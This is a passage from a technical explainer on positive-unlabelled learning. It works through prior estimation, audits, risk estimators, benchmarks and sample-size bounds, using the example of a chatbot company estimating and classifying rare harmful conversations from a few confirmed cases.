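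In the dual-use example, the average score is 0.067 and the estimate of π is 0.003. The method can also go wrong when the data do determine the prior. Suppose 500 of the harmful conversations are blatant and resemble no safe conversation, while the other 500 are veiled and look like 49,500 safe ones. Accurate scores would be 0.2 for the blatant conversations and 0.002 for the veiled ones. The average over the harmful conversations is 0.101, so the company would estimate that it had 1,980 harmful conversations, nearly twice the true number.

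The rarity of harm causes most of this error. If half of all conversations were harmful and the same 5% of safe ones resembled the veiled kind, a veiled conversation would still be 91% likely to be harmful, and the method would overestimate π by only 5%. Elkan and Noto tested the method on easier data like this. On artificial data in which a third of the points were positive, they used 20 labelled examples to estimate c at 0.193, when the true value was 0.2. On their protein records, 38% of which were positive, every estimate was within 0.15% of the best available figure.

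The method also needs scores that are accurate probabilities, which many classifiers do not produce without further adjustment. Elkan and Noto mention another estimator, the highest score in the held-out data, because no score can exceed c. It would still work with the veiled conversations, since it needs only one type of case that is certain to be harmful, but it depends on a single noisy score, and they recommend the average.

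### Finding the best bin

Best bin estimation is a compromise between the average and the maximum. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) proposed it in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* for high-dimensional data such as images and text. It uses only the order of the scores, so the scores don't have to be accurate probabilities. The company would follow these steps, counting the 200 confirmed conversations as part of the traffic so that the result is π.

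1. Train a classifier to separate confirmed conversations from the traffic, holding out part of each.
2. For every possible threshold, calculate the share of held-out confirmed conversations that score above it (q_p) and the share of held-out traffic that does (q_u).
3. Divide q_u by q_p.
4. Add a margin for sampling error to each ratio, pick the threshold where the sum is smallest, and report the ratio at that threshold.

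Writing q_n for the share of safe conversations above the threshold, the ratio under SCAR is:

q_u / q_p = π + (1 − π) × q_n / q_p

The last term cannot be negative, so apart from sampling error every ratio is at least π, and the smallest ratio is the closest to π. If some threshold has only harmful conversations above it, the ratio there is exactly π. Garg and colleagues call the group above such a threshold a pure positive bin. In the example of blatant and veiled harm, the bin holding the 500 blatant conversations contains 0.05% of the traffic and 50% of the confirmed cases. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.001, the correct answer.

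If the bin contains safe conversations as well as harmful ones, the estimate is too high by the ratio of safe to harmful conversations in the bin. For the earlier classifier, with a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the overestimate of π would be about 1% if half of all conversations were harmful. At a prior of 0.001, the bin would hold 9,990 safe conversations and 900 harmful ones out of a million, so the estimate would be about 12 times the true value. To keep the error to 10% or less with a bin that catches half of the harmful conversations, the company would need a threshold that puts no more than 50 of the 999,000 safe conversations in the bin.

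The margin can make the estimate worse. With 100 confirmed conversations and 500,000 conversations from the traffic, all held out, and a confidence level of 90%, the margin is about 0.14 divided by q_p. A strict threshold that catches half of the harmful conversations and no harmless ones has a ratio of 0.001 and a margin of 0.28. The looser threshold with 90% recall has a ratio of 0.012 and a margin of 0.15. The method chooses the looser threshold because its ratio and margin have a smaller sum, and it therefore reports 12,100 harmful conversations. Garg and colleagues also prove a tighter margin, which would favour the strict threshold here, but it is still about 0.004, four times the quantity that the company wants to estimate.

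Garg and colleagues report that minimising the ratio without the margin gives poor estimates, because a threshold with very few cases above it can have a low ratio by chance. *Positive-Unlabeled Preference Optimization For Chest X-ray Report Generation* (2026) uses best bin estimation to find the prevalence of positives, but describes the method as minimising the plain ratio.

Garg and colleagues' experiments do not show how the method behaves when harm is rare. In the main comparison, half of the unlabelled cases were positive. On film reviews, the average error in the estimated share was 0.011 for best bin estimation and 0.12 for Elkan and Noto's method. On a set of photographs, the errors were 0.091 and 0.192, and a version that alternates between estimating the share and retraining the classifier reduced the error to 0.026. An error of 0.026 is about 5% of a true share of 0.5, but it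 would be 26 times a true share of 0.001. For the two simpler methods, they also used true labels to decide when to stop training the classifier, which a team with only PU data cannot do. The stopping point matters because large networks gradually memorise the unlabelled positives as negatives, which makes the estimates worse.

Kumar and Lambert tested several estimators at lower rates, noting that few had been assessed where positives make up 5% or less of the pool. When the true share was 1%, the widely used method DEDPUL estimated 2% or more on every dataset that satisfied SCAR. Their own SCAR estimator, PULSCAR, came closer, but its percentage error also grew as the share shrank. It always overestimated the share in their simulations under SCAR, so they suggest treating its result as an upper limit. The chatbot example has a prior of 0.1%, which is only ten times PULSCAR's search step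 of 0.0001 and a tenth of the lowest rate they tested.

Part of the overestimate comes from how some methods fit the data. *Cost-Sensitive Unbiased Risk Estimation for Multi-Class Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2025) describes a correction for methods that scale up the positive distribution until it matches the pool. The correction rules out any scale at which some type of case would have more positives than total cases. It cannot help with dual-use questions, where the higher prior fits the data well. Biased selection can instead make the estimate too low, as in the example with two languages. A company with both problems would not know whether its estimate was too high or too low.

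### Auditing a random sample

Reading conversations chosen at random avoids these assumptions, because the sample includes harmful conversations in proportion to their number, whether or not they resemble the confirmed ones. But when harmful conversations are rare, a precise estimate requires a lot of reading. If the true rate is 0.1% and a company reads 3,000 conversations, it will find about 3 harmful ones on average, with a 5% chance of finding none. A count of 3 gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.02% to 0.29%, or between 200 and 2,900 harmful conversations in the million.

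The precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many harmful conversations reviewers find. If they find k, the standard error is about 1/√k of the estimate. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires finding about 100 harmful conversations, which takes about 100,000 reviews if 1 in 1,000 conversations is harmful.

| Conversations read | Harmful ones found, on average | Relative standard error | 95% interval if the count equals the average |
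|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 3 | 58% | 0.02% to 0.29% |
| 10,000 | 10 | 32% | 0.05% to 0.18% |
| 30,000 | 30 | 18% | 0.07% to 0.14% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.08% to 0.12% |

At two minutes a conversation, the smallest of these audits takes 100 hours and the largest takes about 3,300, nearly two years of one person's work. The small audit is still worth doing because, even with its wide interval, it would show that the 1.2% estimate from the impure bin is badly wrong.

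If about one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, and reviewers wrongly mark one safe conversation in 1,000 as harmful, the count would double. Rereading everything they marked would catch most of these errors and take little work, since so few conversations are marked. Harm that reviewers miss is harder to correct, because finding it would mean rereading the whole sample. On dual-use questions, reviewers who see only the text cannot judge intent any better than the classifier can, so they need more information about the user or a definition of harm that depends only on content.

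Any estimate also goes out of date. *Prior shift estimation for positive unlabeled data* (2025) points out that most methods assume the same prior in the training data and the new data. It offers a way to estimate the new prior from old PU data and new unlabelled cases. A company could instead repeat its audit, which would also pick up kinds of harm missing from the old data.

### What a wrong prior costs

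Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, ask how well any method can do if it does not know the prior. They assume SCAR and the two-sample setting, and they measure error as the share of all cases that a classifier gets wrong. Their lower bound applies to any learning method and any amount of data, provided that the method has at least two different classifiers to choose from. For any prior π there is a situation, with a prior of either π or 1 − π, in which the method's error is at least

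max(π, 1 − π) / min(π, 1 − π)

times the error of the best classifier available to it. At a prior of 0.1 the factor is 9, and at 0.001 it is 999.

The proof uses a case x that two of the classifiers label differently, and two imagined worlds in which every case looks exactly like x. In the first world 10% of cases are positive, and in the second 90% are. The confirmed positives and the unlabelled cases are all copies of x in both worlds, so the method receives the same data and must give the same answer. If it labels x negative, it is wrong about 90% of cases in the second world, where labelling x positive would have been wrong about only 10%. If it labels x positive, it does equally badly in the first world. Giving the method the best achievable error would not help, because that is 10% in both worlds.

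This argument doesn't apply to a company that knows harm is rare. The proof works only if priors of 0.001 and 0.999 are equally credible, and anyone who has read a few dozen random conversations can rule out 0.999. That leaves only the first world, where the prior is 0.001 and the company achieves the lowest possible error by calling x safe.

This is less reassuring than it seems, because counting errors treats a missed attack and a false alarm as equally bad. Suppose the company considers a miss 500 times as bad as a false alarm. It should leave x unflagged if 0.1% of such cases are harmful but flag it if 0.3% are, and it may not be able to tell from PU data which rate is correct. The wrong choice would at most double its expected loss, though, which is far better than a factor of 999.

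Mansouri and Ben-David also show what an approximate prior is worth. Their method picks the classifier with the lowest value of

(share of unlabelled cases flagged) + γ × (share of confirmed positives missed)

where γ is a number that the user sets. With γ = 2π, this sum equals the classifier's true error plus π. Since π is the same for every classifier, the lowest sum belongs to the most accurate one. A user with an estimate π̂ would set γ = 2π̂. Apart from sampling error, the chosen classifier's error is then at most this many times the best achievable error:

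max((γ − π)/π, π/(γ − π))

The method in effect gives missed positives a weight of γ − π, where the correct weight is π, so overestimating and underestimating the prior have unequal effects. If the estimate is double the true prior, γ is 4π and the weight is three times the correct value. If the estimate is 40% too low, γ is 1.2π and the weight is a fifth of the correct value. If the estimate is half the true prior, the weight is zero and the method does not penalise missed harmful cases.

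The guarantee is weak at a prior of 0.001, because a classifier that never flags anything is wrong only 0.1% of the time. If the best classifier is wrong 0.05% of the time, the guarantee's factor of 3 allows an error of 0.15%, which is worse than never flagging. The guarantee also has a sampling term, and 200 confirmed cases are far too few to make it small.

The lopsided penalty is still useful when a company has to choose a training prior from an audit. When the true rate is 0.1%, about one in five audits of 3,000 conversations finds at most one harmful conversation, so the estimate is less than half the true rate. If the company finds three and trains with the top of its interval, 0.29%, missed positives are weighted by a factor of just under 5. At the bottom of the interval, 0.02%, their weight would be negative, and the method would prefer a classifier that flags nothing.

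## Training on confirmed positives and unlabelled cases

The simplest way to train on PU data is to treat every unlabelled conversation as safe, which doesn't require an estimate of π. Under SCAR, the resulting scores should rank conversations correctly, but none should exceed c. If c is 0.2, a threshold of 0.5 would therefore flag nothing.

In *Noisy-Pair Robust Representation Alignment for Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, Zhao, Tu and colleagues (2025) tried this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with 1,000 labelled positives. The classifier labelled about 60% of the images correctly, roughly what it would have scored by calling every image negative. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100, was 2.4.

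Lowering the threshold helps only if the classifier ranks cases well, and with few labels it may not. Zavitsanos and Paliouras (2026), in *Focused PU learning from imbalanced data*, trained boosted decision trees this way on 14 datasets in which 1% to 14% of cases were positive. With a random quarter of the positives labelled, the average AUROC was 0.59, against 0.90 with full labels. AUROC is the probability that a random positive scores above a random negative, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. SCAR guarantees a correct ranking only if the label probabilities are accurate, and the trees had few labelled positives to learn them from. The dataset with the rarest positives had 50 among 5,000 cases, and only about nine of the 50 were labelled in the training data. But a shortage of labels can't be the whole explanation, because the average was still only 0.63 with three-quarters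 of the positives labelled.

### The unbiased risk

In 2015, du Plessis, Niu and Sugiyama published a formula that corrects for the hidden positives during training. Many current methods build on it.

Training works by lowering a classifier's loss, a penalty on each case that grows as the score moves away from the label. Under the common logistic loss, a conversation that the classifier considers 90% likely to be harmful costs 0.11 if its label is "harmful" and 2.30 if its label is "safe". The risk is the average loss over all traffic. The derivation uses four averages:

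- H₊ is the loss on harmful conversations with the label "harmful".
- H₋ is the loss on harmful conversations with the label "safe".
- S₋ is the loss on safe conversations with the label "safe".
- T₋ is the loss on all traffic with the label "safe".

With full labels, the company would minimise the ordinary risk:

R = πH₊ + (1 − π)S₋

It has no confirmed safe conversations from which to calculate S₋. But the traffic is a mixture of harmful and safe conversations, so:

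T₋ = πH₋ + (1 − π)S₋

Moving the harmful part to the other side gives:

(1 − π)S₋ = T₋ − πH₋

Substituting this into the first equation removes S₋:

R = πH₊ + T₋ − πH₋

The company can estimate H₊ and H₋ from the confirmed conversations, T₋ from the traffic, and π from an audit or one of the estimators in the previous section. In the running example, each of the million conversations counts once as safe. Each confirmed conversation also counts five times as harmful and minus five times as safe, because it represents itself and four hidden ones. The negative weight cancels the penalty for giving high scores to those five conversations, which are counted as safe in the traffic.

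The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many samples would match the risk with full labels. *Asymptotically Exact Negative Guidance of Diffusion Models via Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (2026), which applies the formula to generative models, points out that the best classifier is also the same as under full supervision, given a suitable loss and a flexible enough model, though this result assumes unlimited data.

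It also assumes SCAR, because H₊ and H₋ come from the confirmed cases. Zavitsanos and Paliouras show that under biased selection the error in the estimated risk is π times the covariance, over all positives, between e(x)/c and the difference between the two losses. Changing the loss function would not remove this error. In the example with two languages, suppose the classifier gives harmful English conversations a probability of 0.9 and the other harmful conversations 0.1. Because 90% of the confirmed cases are in English, the estimated risk is too low by about 0.0018. All the harmful conversations together add only 0.0012 to the true risk, so the estimate completely hides the classifier's failure on the other languages.

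### When the estimate falls below zero

The difference T₋ − πH₋ represents (1 − π)S₋, which cannot be negative because losses are never negative. However, an estimate of it can be negative, and often is when the model is flexible.

Suppose 10% of the cases in some dataset are positive, and a large neural network has seen the same confirmed cases many times. It gives them high scores, so their average loss under the label "safe" is 1.5. It gives nearly everything in the pool a low score, so T₋ is only 0.12. The difference is then

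0.12 − 0.1 × 1.5 = −0.03

If the hidden positives scored like the confirmed ones, they alone would add 0.15 to T₋. The network has therefore learned to recognise the individual labelled cases instead of what positives have in common. Further training makes this worse, because under the logistic loss the estimated risk falls without limit as the scores of the confirmed cases rise.

Kiryo and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator* (2017). They replace any negative value of the difference with zero:

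R = πH₊ + max(0, T₋ − πH₋)

Neural networks train on small batches of cases, and the algorithm calculates the difference for each batch. If the difference is zero or more, the algorithm takes an ordinary step that lowers the risk. If the difference is negative, it takes a step that raises the difference, which partly undoes the memorisation. The new estimate is biased because it raises values that are too low but doesn't lower those that are too high. Kiryo and colleagues prove that the resulting classifier's error still has a bound of the same order as under the unbiased risk estimate.

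How much the non-negative risk helps depends on how people train the classifier. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Zhao and colleagues, accuracy was 65.5% with the unbiased risk and 87.3% with the non-negative risk. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues used the same photographs but different positive classes, and corrected both methods for one-sample data. There, the unbiased risk reached 85.9% and the non-negative risk 85.5%. The unbiased risk may have done so well because Wang and colleagues checked each classifier every 100 steps and kept the best version, so they could stop before memorisation did much damage.

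Some later methods take the absolute value of the difference, so −0.03 becomes 0.03 instead of zero. *A Unified and Stable Risk Minimization Framework for Weakly Supervised Learning* (2025) replaces the cut-off with a different stabilised estimate, which is also meant to tolerate moderate errors in the prior. *Positive-Unlabeled Diffusion Models for Preventing Sensitive Data Generation* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) uses the non-negative risk to train an image generator not to reproduce unwanted images hidden in its training data. The loss depends on how well the generator can remove noise from an image. In a demonstration with handwritten digits, odd numbers served as the unwanted images and made up 10% of the unlabelled data. A generator with ordinary training produced odd numbers, while one trained with this method produced only even numbers.

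When harm is rare, the non-negative version can act against memorisation that has not happened, and these tests would not reveal the problem. Suppose a good classifier has an average loss of 3 on harmful conversations with the label "safe" and 0.001 on safe ones. Over all traffic, T₋ is 0.004 and the difference is 0.001. But 37% of random batches of 1,000 conversations contain no harmful ones. In those batches, T₋ is 0.001 and the difference is −0.002, which would trigger the algorithm's response to memorisation. Larger batches would make this less common.

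### Putting the confirmed cases back

The formula needs T₋ to be an average over all traffic. A two-sample pool provides that, but a one-sample pool lacks the confirmed cases, which lowers its share of positives, π̄, to 0.0008 in the running example. If the company calculated T₋ from the pool alone, it would subtract the losses of 1,000 harmful conversations from a pool that holds 800. Wang and colleagues call the mismatch internal label shift, and show that it changes the expected value of the estimated risk by

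(π̄ − π)(H₋ − S₋)

This is negative for any classifier that scores harmful conversations above safe ones, and it becomes more negative as the scores of the harmful ones rise. Training then favours high scores for anything that resembles a confirmed case, so the classifier flags too many conversations. More labels make the problem worse because staff have removed more positives from the pool. In the benchmark, the accuracy of uncorrected methods fell as the number of labelled positives grew.

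One correction is to change the weights. Writing U₋ for the average loss over the pool alone, the risk is:

R = πH₊ − (1 − c)πH₋ + (1 − cπ)U₋

The other is to use the 200 confirmed conversations as positives and also put them back into the pool when calculating T₋. The two are equivalent. In both, each confirmed conversation counts five times as harmful and a net minus four times as safe. Bekker and colleagues' method gives the same weights to a case with a propensity of 0.2.

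On one CIFAR-10 task, putting the labelled positives back into the unlabelled set raised accuracy with the unbiased risk from 80.2% to 85.9%. On a second task, with other classes as the positives, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 77.2%. With the non-negative risk, accuracy on the first task rose from 82.0% to 85.5%, as precision rose by more than recall fell. There were exceptions, although Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent across methods. Dist-PU, which pushes the share of cases classified as positive towards the prior, gained 5.4 points on the first task but lost 0.9 on the second. A company with one-sample data should usually make the correction, since it takes almost no effort to apply.

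### When almost every case is safe

At a prior of 0.001, a classifier that never flags anything is more accurate than the one in the earlier example, which has 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. A classifier is more accurate than one that never flags only if more than half of its flags are correct. Training for plain accuracy can therefore produce a classifier that flags almost nothing, even with the correct prior and all the corrections above.

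The company can change this by giving missed harm more weight. If it considers a miss 500 times as bad as a false alarm, it can minimise

500πH₊ + (T₋ − πH₋)

π must stay at 0.001 in both places because it describes the traffic. The 500 reflects the company's preference. With accurate probabilities, the best classifier under this risk flags any conversation whose probability of being harmful is above about 0.2%, instead of above 50%. The weight adds no information about what harm looks like, which still comes from the same 200 cases.

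Li, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Positive and Negative Classification Error Rates in Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, trace part of the problem to the non-negative estimator. Training pushes its estimate of the negative-class risk towards zero, so the classifier makes few errors on negatives but too many on positives. They assume the two classes should have similar risks, so they stop the estimate for negatives from falling below the risk for positives and add a constraint that pushes the two risks towards equality.

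A result from Zhao and colleagues may reflect the same imbalance. On CIFAR-10, training with the non-negative risk gave 87.3% accuracy with an estimated prior but only 83.3% with the true one. If the estimate was too high, it would have given positives more weight and partly offset the tendency to favour negatives.

Li and colleagues report that their risk estimator gives higher accuracy than others. But equal error rates are a poor aim when harm is rare. If 1,000 of a million conversations were harmful, a classifier that misclassified 5% of each class would miss 50 harmful conversations and wrongly flag 49,950 safe ones, so its precision would be below 2%.

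Zavitsanos and Paliouras designed their estimator, iFPU, for imbalanced data. It uses the non-negative risk with a focal loss, which reduces the loss on cases that the classifier already gets right. If the classifier gives a positive case the probability p, the focal loss is the logistic loss multiplied by (1 − p)³. This lowers the loss from 0.11 to about 0.0001 for a positive with a probability of 0.9, and from 2.30 to 1.68 for one with a probability of 0.1. The loss on the harder case is therefore about 16,000 times the loss on the easier one, compared with 22 times under the logistic loss.

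The table gives the average results on the 14 datasets with a random quarter of the positives labelled. The last column is the area under the precision–recall curve, which is roughly the average precision as the threshold falls. All the methods use boosted trees except the Hellinger forest, a set of decision trees that chooses its splits with a measure insensitive to the relative sizes of the classes.

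| Training method | AUROC | Precision–recall area |
|---|---|---|
| Pool treated as negative | 0.59 | 0.22 |
| Unbiased risk | 0.77 | 0.37 |
| Non-negative risk | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| iFPU | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| Hellinger forest | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Full labels | 0.90 | 0.65 |

The focal loss put more positives near the top of the ranking, where a team with limited review time would look, but it did not improve the ranking as a whole. The Hellinger forest did at least as well without the focal loss. However, its splits rely on SCAR, so it is unsuited to data with biased selection.

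The type of model mattered more than the choice of risk estimator. When Zavitsanos and Paliouras used the same estimators with a five-layer neural network, the AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.58. An earlier adaptation to imbalance, which in effect repeats the positives more often, scored 0.54, the same as the plain non-negative risk. The datasets are small tables of numbers, on which trees often do well, so the comparison may not carry over to text. But the result suggests that a company should try a different kind of model before a third version of the risk estimator.

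The focal loss also has drawbacks. Its scores can be overconfident or underconfident, so a company that needs probabilities would have to adjust them afterwards. In the pool, it gives the most weight to high-scoring conversations, including hidden positives. Training then depends heavily on the term meant to cancel those positives, and the company estimates that term from only 200 cases.

### Picking likely negatives

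Another family of methods looks for cases in the pool that are almost certainly negative, labels them as negative, and trains a classifier on them and the confirmed positives. An early version uses "spies", which are confirmed positives placed in the pool. The company might hide 30 of its 200 confirmed conversations there and train a classifier with everything in the pool labelled safe. The scores of those 30 would show roughly how the other positives in the pool score. Any unlabelled conversation that scored below the spies would count as safe in a second round of training. Other versions group similar cases and take negatives from the groups furthest from the positives, or use anomaly detection to find doubtful cases in the pool.

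Internal label shift affects these methods less than it affects the unbiased risk, because they don't depend on exact weights. They do depend on the first selection being right. Where harm is rare, it is easy to find conversations that are almost certainly safe, because 99.92% of the pool is safe. Safe conversations that look harmful are difficult to handle.

Suppose the company removes everything the earlier classifier flags from its pool. This removes 720 of the 800 hidden positives, but also the 9,990 safe conversations most like the harmful ones. A new classifier is then trained on the confirmed conversations about poisons, plenty of recipes and computer code, and hardly any innocent questions about toxicology. It could separate its training data almost perfectly and still flag most of the 9,990.

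Biased selection causes the opposite error. If the spies are mostly in English, harmful conversations in languages that reviewers rarely read would score below them and enter the second round as negatives. The new classifier would then rate similar conversations even lower. If there are very few confirmed cases, there are also too few spies to estimate where hidden positives score.

Newer methods revise the selection during training. Garg and colleagues combined best bin estimation with CVIR, a rule that uses the estimated prior to decide how many of the highest-scoring unlabelled cases to leave out of each round. A case left out in one round can return in the next, so an early mistake can be corrected. But repeated selection can also fail badly. Holistic-PU, a 2023 method that picks negatives by following how each case's score changes during training, classified almost every image as positive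 on the first CIFAR-10 task in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, and its accuracy was only 50.2%. Its accuracy was 81.8% when Wang and colleagues chose its settings using true labels, which a team with PU data doesn't have.

*A Closer Look to Positive-Unlabeled Learning from Fine-grained Perspectives* separately tests risk estimators and methods that assign provisional labels, then proposes combining the two.

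### Learning better representations

A neural network turns each case into a list of numbers, called its representation, and calculates a score from it. Classification is easy if positives and negatives have clearly different representations. Zhao and colleagues argue that weak representations are the main reason PU methods do worse than full supervision on complicated data. In their plots, the representations of positives and negatives overlapped heavily under two recent PU methods but separated cleanly under supervised training.

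Their method, NcPU, pulls together the representations of cases predicted to belong to the same class. Most of the class labels are the method's own predictions, so some pairs wrongly join cases from different classes. A wrong pair usually starts far apart, and under the usual loss, distant pairs pull harder than close ones. If the similarity of two representations is 0 for a wrong pair and 0.9 for a correct one, the wrong pair pulls more than twice as hard. NcPU takes the square root of the distance term in the loss, which makes the correct pair pull about 1.4 times as hard as the wrong one.

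The second part of NcPU updates the guessed labels. Every unlabelled case starts as a negative. The method keeps an average representation for each class and moves each case's label towards the class whose average is nearer. Without fixed negatives, this process tends to label everything positive. On CIFAR-100, a harder set of photographs, it reached a recall of 98.7% but a precision of only 67.2%. When Zhao and colleagues also fixed confidently rejected cases as negatives, recall fell to 0.5%. In the full version, a case that the classifier confidently rejects becomes a negative, but it gets back its gradually updated label if the classifier later stops rejecting it. This version reached a recall of 87.3% and a precision of 89.1%.

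NcPU reached 88.3% accuracy on CIFAR-100, compared with 75.4% for the best earlier method that needed no labelled negatives. When Zhao and colleagues trained a supervised classifier with the same representation loss as NcPU, it reached 94.6%, so the missing labels lowered accuracy by about 6 points. An ordinary supervised classifier, without that loss, reached 89.7%, only 1.4 points above NcPU.

The improved representations account for most of the gain. Adding the new loss to the non-negative risk, with the true prior, raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 71.2% to 87.8%, almost as high as the full method. Adding it to the unbiased risk raised accuracy from 61.7% to 83.7%. A team that already uses either risk could therefore get most of the benefit by adding this loss, without guessing labels.

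The remaining gap was larger in a test closer to real use. On xBD, a collection of satellite images from nineteen disasters, the task was to find damaged buildings using 500 labelled examples. NcPU's accuracy was within a point of the supervised classifier's, but its F1 score was 64.8, compared with 73.3. Most of the buildings were undamaged, so accuracy was a poor measure of how well either classifier found the damaged ones.

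Zhao and colleagues tested only images and left other kinds of data to future work. The new loss could also fail when harm is rare. If NcPU's guesses were as precise as the earlier classifier's flags, only 8% of the conversations it marked as harmful would actually be harmful, and fewer than 1 in 100 pairs drawn from that group would consist of two harmful conversations. Making the correct pairs pull 1.4 times as hard would not be enough to outweigh the others.

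### A classifier that needs no training on the company's data

*In-Context Positive-Unlabeled Learning* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes PUICL, a model that can be used on a new dataset without further training. PUICL is a transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, but it has only 1.23 million parameters. The researchers trained it once, for about 15 hours on two processors, on artificial datasets for which they knew every true label. A user gives it a table of confirmed positives and unlabelled cases, and it returns a probability for each unlabelled case. It does not need an estimate of the prior.

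Each artificial dataset came from randomly generated relationships between features and class, so the model trained on many kinds of PU problems. Earlier models of this kind, built for fully labelled data, fill in a missing label with the average of the known ones. In PU data every known label is positive, so this method would mark every unlabelled case as positive. PUICL uses a separate marker for "unlabelled" and learns during training how to interpret it. It also compares the unlabelled cases with one another, so the probability for one conversation depends on which others are in the table.

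On 20 tasks made from standard datasets, the method's average AUROC was 0.882, against 0.841 for the best of four other methods. Its average accuracy was 80.2%, against 78.6% for the best alternative, and its average F1 score was just below the highest. The four alternatives did not include the non-negative risk.

Each full-sized task had about 200 labelled positives, as in the chatbot example, but only 800 unlabelled cases, half of them positive. Liu and colleagues trained PUICL on artificial data with 5 to 20 features, no more than twice as many unlabelled cases as labelled ones, and a prior between 0.1 and 0.9. The company has about 5,000 unlabelled conversations for each confirmed one. If it split them into tables of 400, nearly three-quarters of the tables would contain no harmful conversations. PUICL's training data included no pool in which fewer than a tenth of the cases were positive,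 so it might well label dozens of conversations in every table as harmful. Liu and colleagues say they cannot guarantee its performance outside the range it was trained on. They also built SCAR into the artificial data, and the model gives no estimate of π that a user could check against an audit.

### How the methods compare

Papers on PU learning often test methods under different conditions, which makes their results hard to compare. Wang and colleagues presented a common benchmark at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations. It covers 17 algorithms and four datasets, two of images and two of tabular data, each with two definitions of the positive class. They tried 10 random settings of each algorithm on each of three random splits of the data. They chose among the settings using measures that need only PU data, and they also report results for settings chosen using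 true labels.

The table gives the percentage accuracy of selected methods on the image tasks. Settings were chosen using an estimate of accuracy that requires the prior but no negatives. ImageNette is a set of photographs of ten easily distinguished kinds of object, such as churches and golf balls. "Corrected" means the confirmed positives were put back into the pool. PUSB allows for selection bias, and P³Mix-C trains on blends of pairs of cases.

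| Method | Year | CIFAR-10, task 1 | CIFAR-10, task 2 | ImageNette, task 1 | ImageNette, task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbiased risk | 2015 | 80.2 | 66.2 | 71.1 | 60.4 |
| Unbiased risk, corrected | 2015 | 85.9 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 72.6 |
| Non-negative risk, corrected | 2017 | 85.5 | 77.7 | 76.5 | 74.4 |
| PUSB, corrected | 2019 | 86.2 | **79.1** | 76.4 | 73.0 |
| CVIR | 2021 | 85.5 | 78.5 | 78.8 | **76.6** |
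| Dist-PU, corrected | 2022 | **87.1** | 72.6 | 72.0 | 60.4 |
| P³Mix-C | 2022 | 86.4 | 78.1 | **78.8** | 74.2 |
| Holistic-PU | 2023 | 50.2 | 55.6 | 51.2 | 56.1 |

A different method came first on each of the four tasks. Dist-PU led on one and was 16 points behind on another. Some of the smaller differences, including the one between P³Mix-C and CVIR on the first ImageNette task, are within the variation between splits. Wang and colleagues conclude that no algorithm is best on every dataset and measure, and that some early, simple ones already do well. The corrected non-negative risk, from 2017, was within 2.3 points of the best method on all four tasks.

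*PU-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second benchmark from the same conference, covers 18 methods and eight datasets in 2,880 evaluations. It also varies the label frequency and the amount of selection bias, and finds trade-offs between how well methods classify and how much computation they need. According to Wang and colleagues, it assumes that the data used to choose settings have true labels. Its results may therefore be better than a team without confirmed negatives could achieve, as Holistic-PU's results were.

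In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, about half of the classes in each dataset were positive and the labels satisfied SCAR, so the small differences between good methods are weak evidence of which would work best at a prior of 0.001. The closest evidence is the comparison by Zavitsanos and Paliouras, whose rarest positives were still ten times as common as harm in the chatbot example. For the company, the corrected non-negative risk with extra weight on missed harm is a sensible first choice because it is simple and did well in both sets of tests, at least with boosted trees in the second. Any more elaborate method should have to beat it on the company's own conversations.

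## Learning from a handful of confirmed cases

Many safety teams have far fewer than 200 confirmed cases. When a new kind of misuse appears, the company in the example might have three harmful conversations to learn from, and it could not learn what other harmful conversations look like by changing the loss function. Whether three are enough depends mostly on how much the harmful conversations vary and how closely safe ones resemble them.

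### Guarantees for the worst case

Besides their results on unknown priors, Mansouri and Ben-David study how many confirmed positives it takes to guarantee a given accuracy. Suppose that the data satisfy SCAR and that one of the classifiers available to the company makes no mistakes. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of confirmed positives needed is then of the order of

d / ε

Here ε is the tolerated error, the share of all cases that the classifier may get wrong, and d is the VC dimension, which measures how flexible the available classifiers are. It is the largest number of cases that they can label in every possible way. For example, a straight line can split three points in a plane into any two groups, as long as the points don't lie on one line. No set of four points allows this, so d is 3 for straight lines. A linear classifier that reads k features has a d of k + 1.

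The method behind the guarantee considers only the classifiers that flag every confirmed positive, and picks the one that flags the fewest unlabelled cases. It does not use the prior, but it needs about d/ε unlabelled cases as well as the confirmed positives. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that no method can succeed on every problem with substantially fewer confirmed positives, however many unlabelled cases it has. If none of the available classifiers is perfect, the requirement rises to the order of d/ε², even when the prior is known.

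Biased selection raises the requirement for a perfect classifier to the order of

d / (rε)

Each type of case makes up some share of the confirmed positives and some share of all positives. Dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio for each type, and r is the smallest of these ratios. In the earlier example with two languages, r is 0.1/0.5, or 0.2, so the company would need five times as many confirmed cases. If reviewers could never confirm some kind of harm, r would be 0 and no number of confirmed cases would give a guarantee.

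These are worst-case results. Every learning method needs this many positives on some distribution of cases, but the company's traffic may be much easier. The formula is an especially poor forecast when harm is rare. At a prior of 0.001, a classifier that never flags anything needs no confirmed cases to reach an error of 0.001, while the formula with ε at 0.001 gives 1,000 × d positives.

It makes more sense here to limit the share of harmful cases that the classifier misses, and the proof of the upper bound uses the confirmed cases only for this. Keeping that share to 10% takes roughly 10 × d confirmed cases, whatever the prior. A linear classifier with 3,584 features would need about 36,000, which is still far more than a handful. Classifiers can do well with fewer when harmful cases have something conspicuous in common, but the bounds don't assume that they do.

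### How overfitting affects the rare class

An activation probe is a small classifier whose features are the numbers a language model computes internally while processing a text. These numbers already represent much of what the text means, so a probe can learn from fewer examples than a classifier that starts from the words. But a probe typically uses thousands of features, so a team with three confirmed cases has far more features than positive examples.

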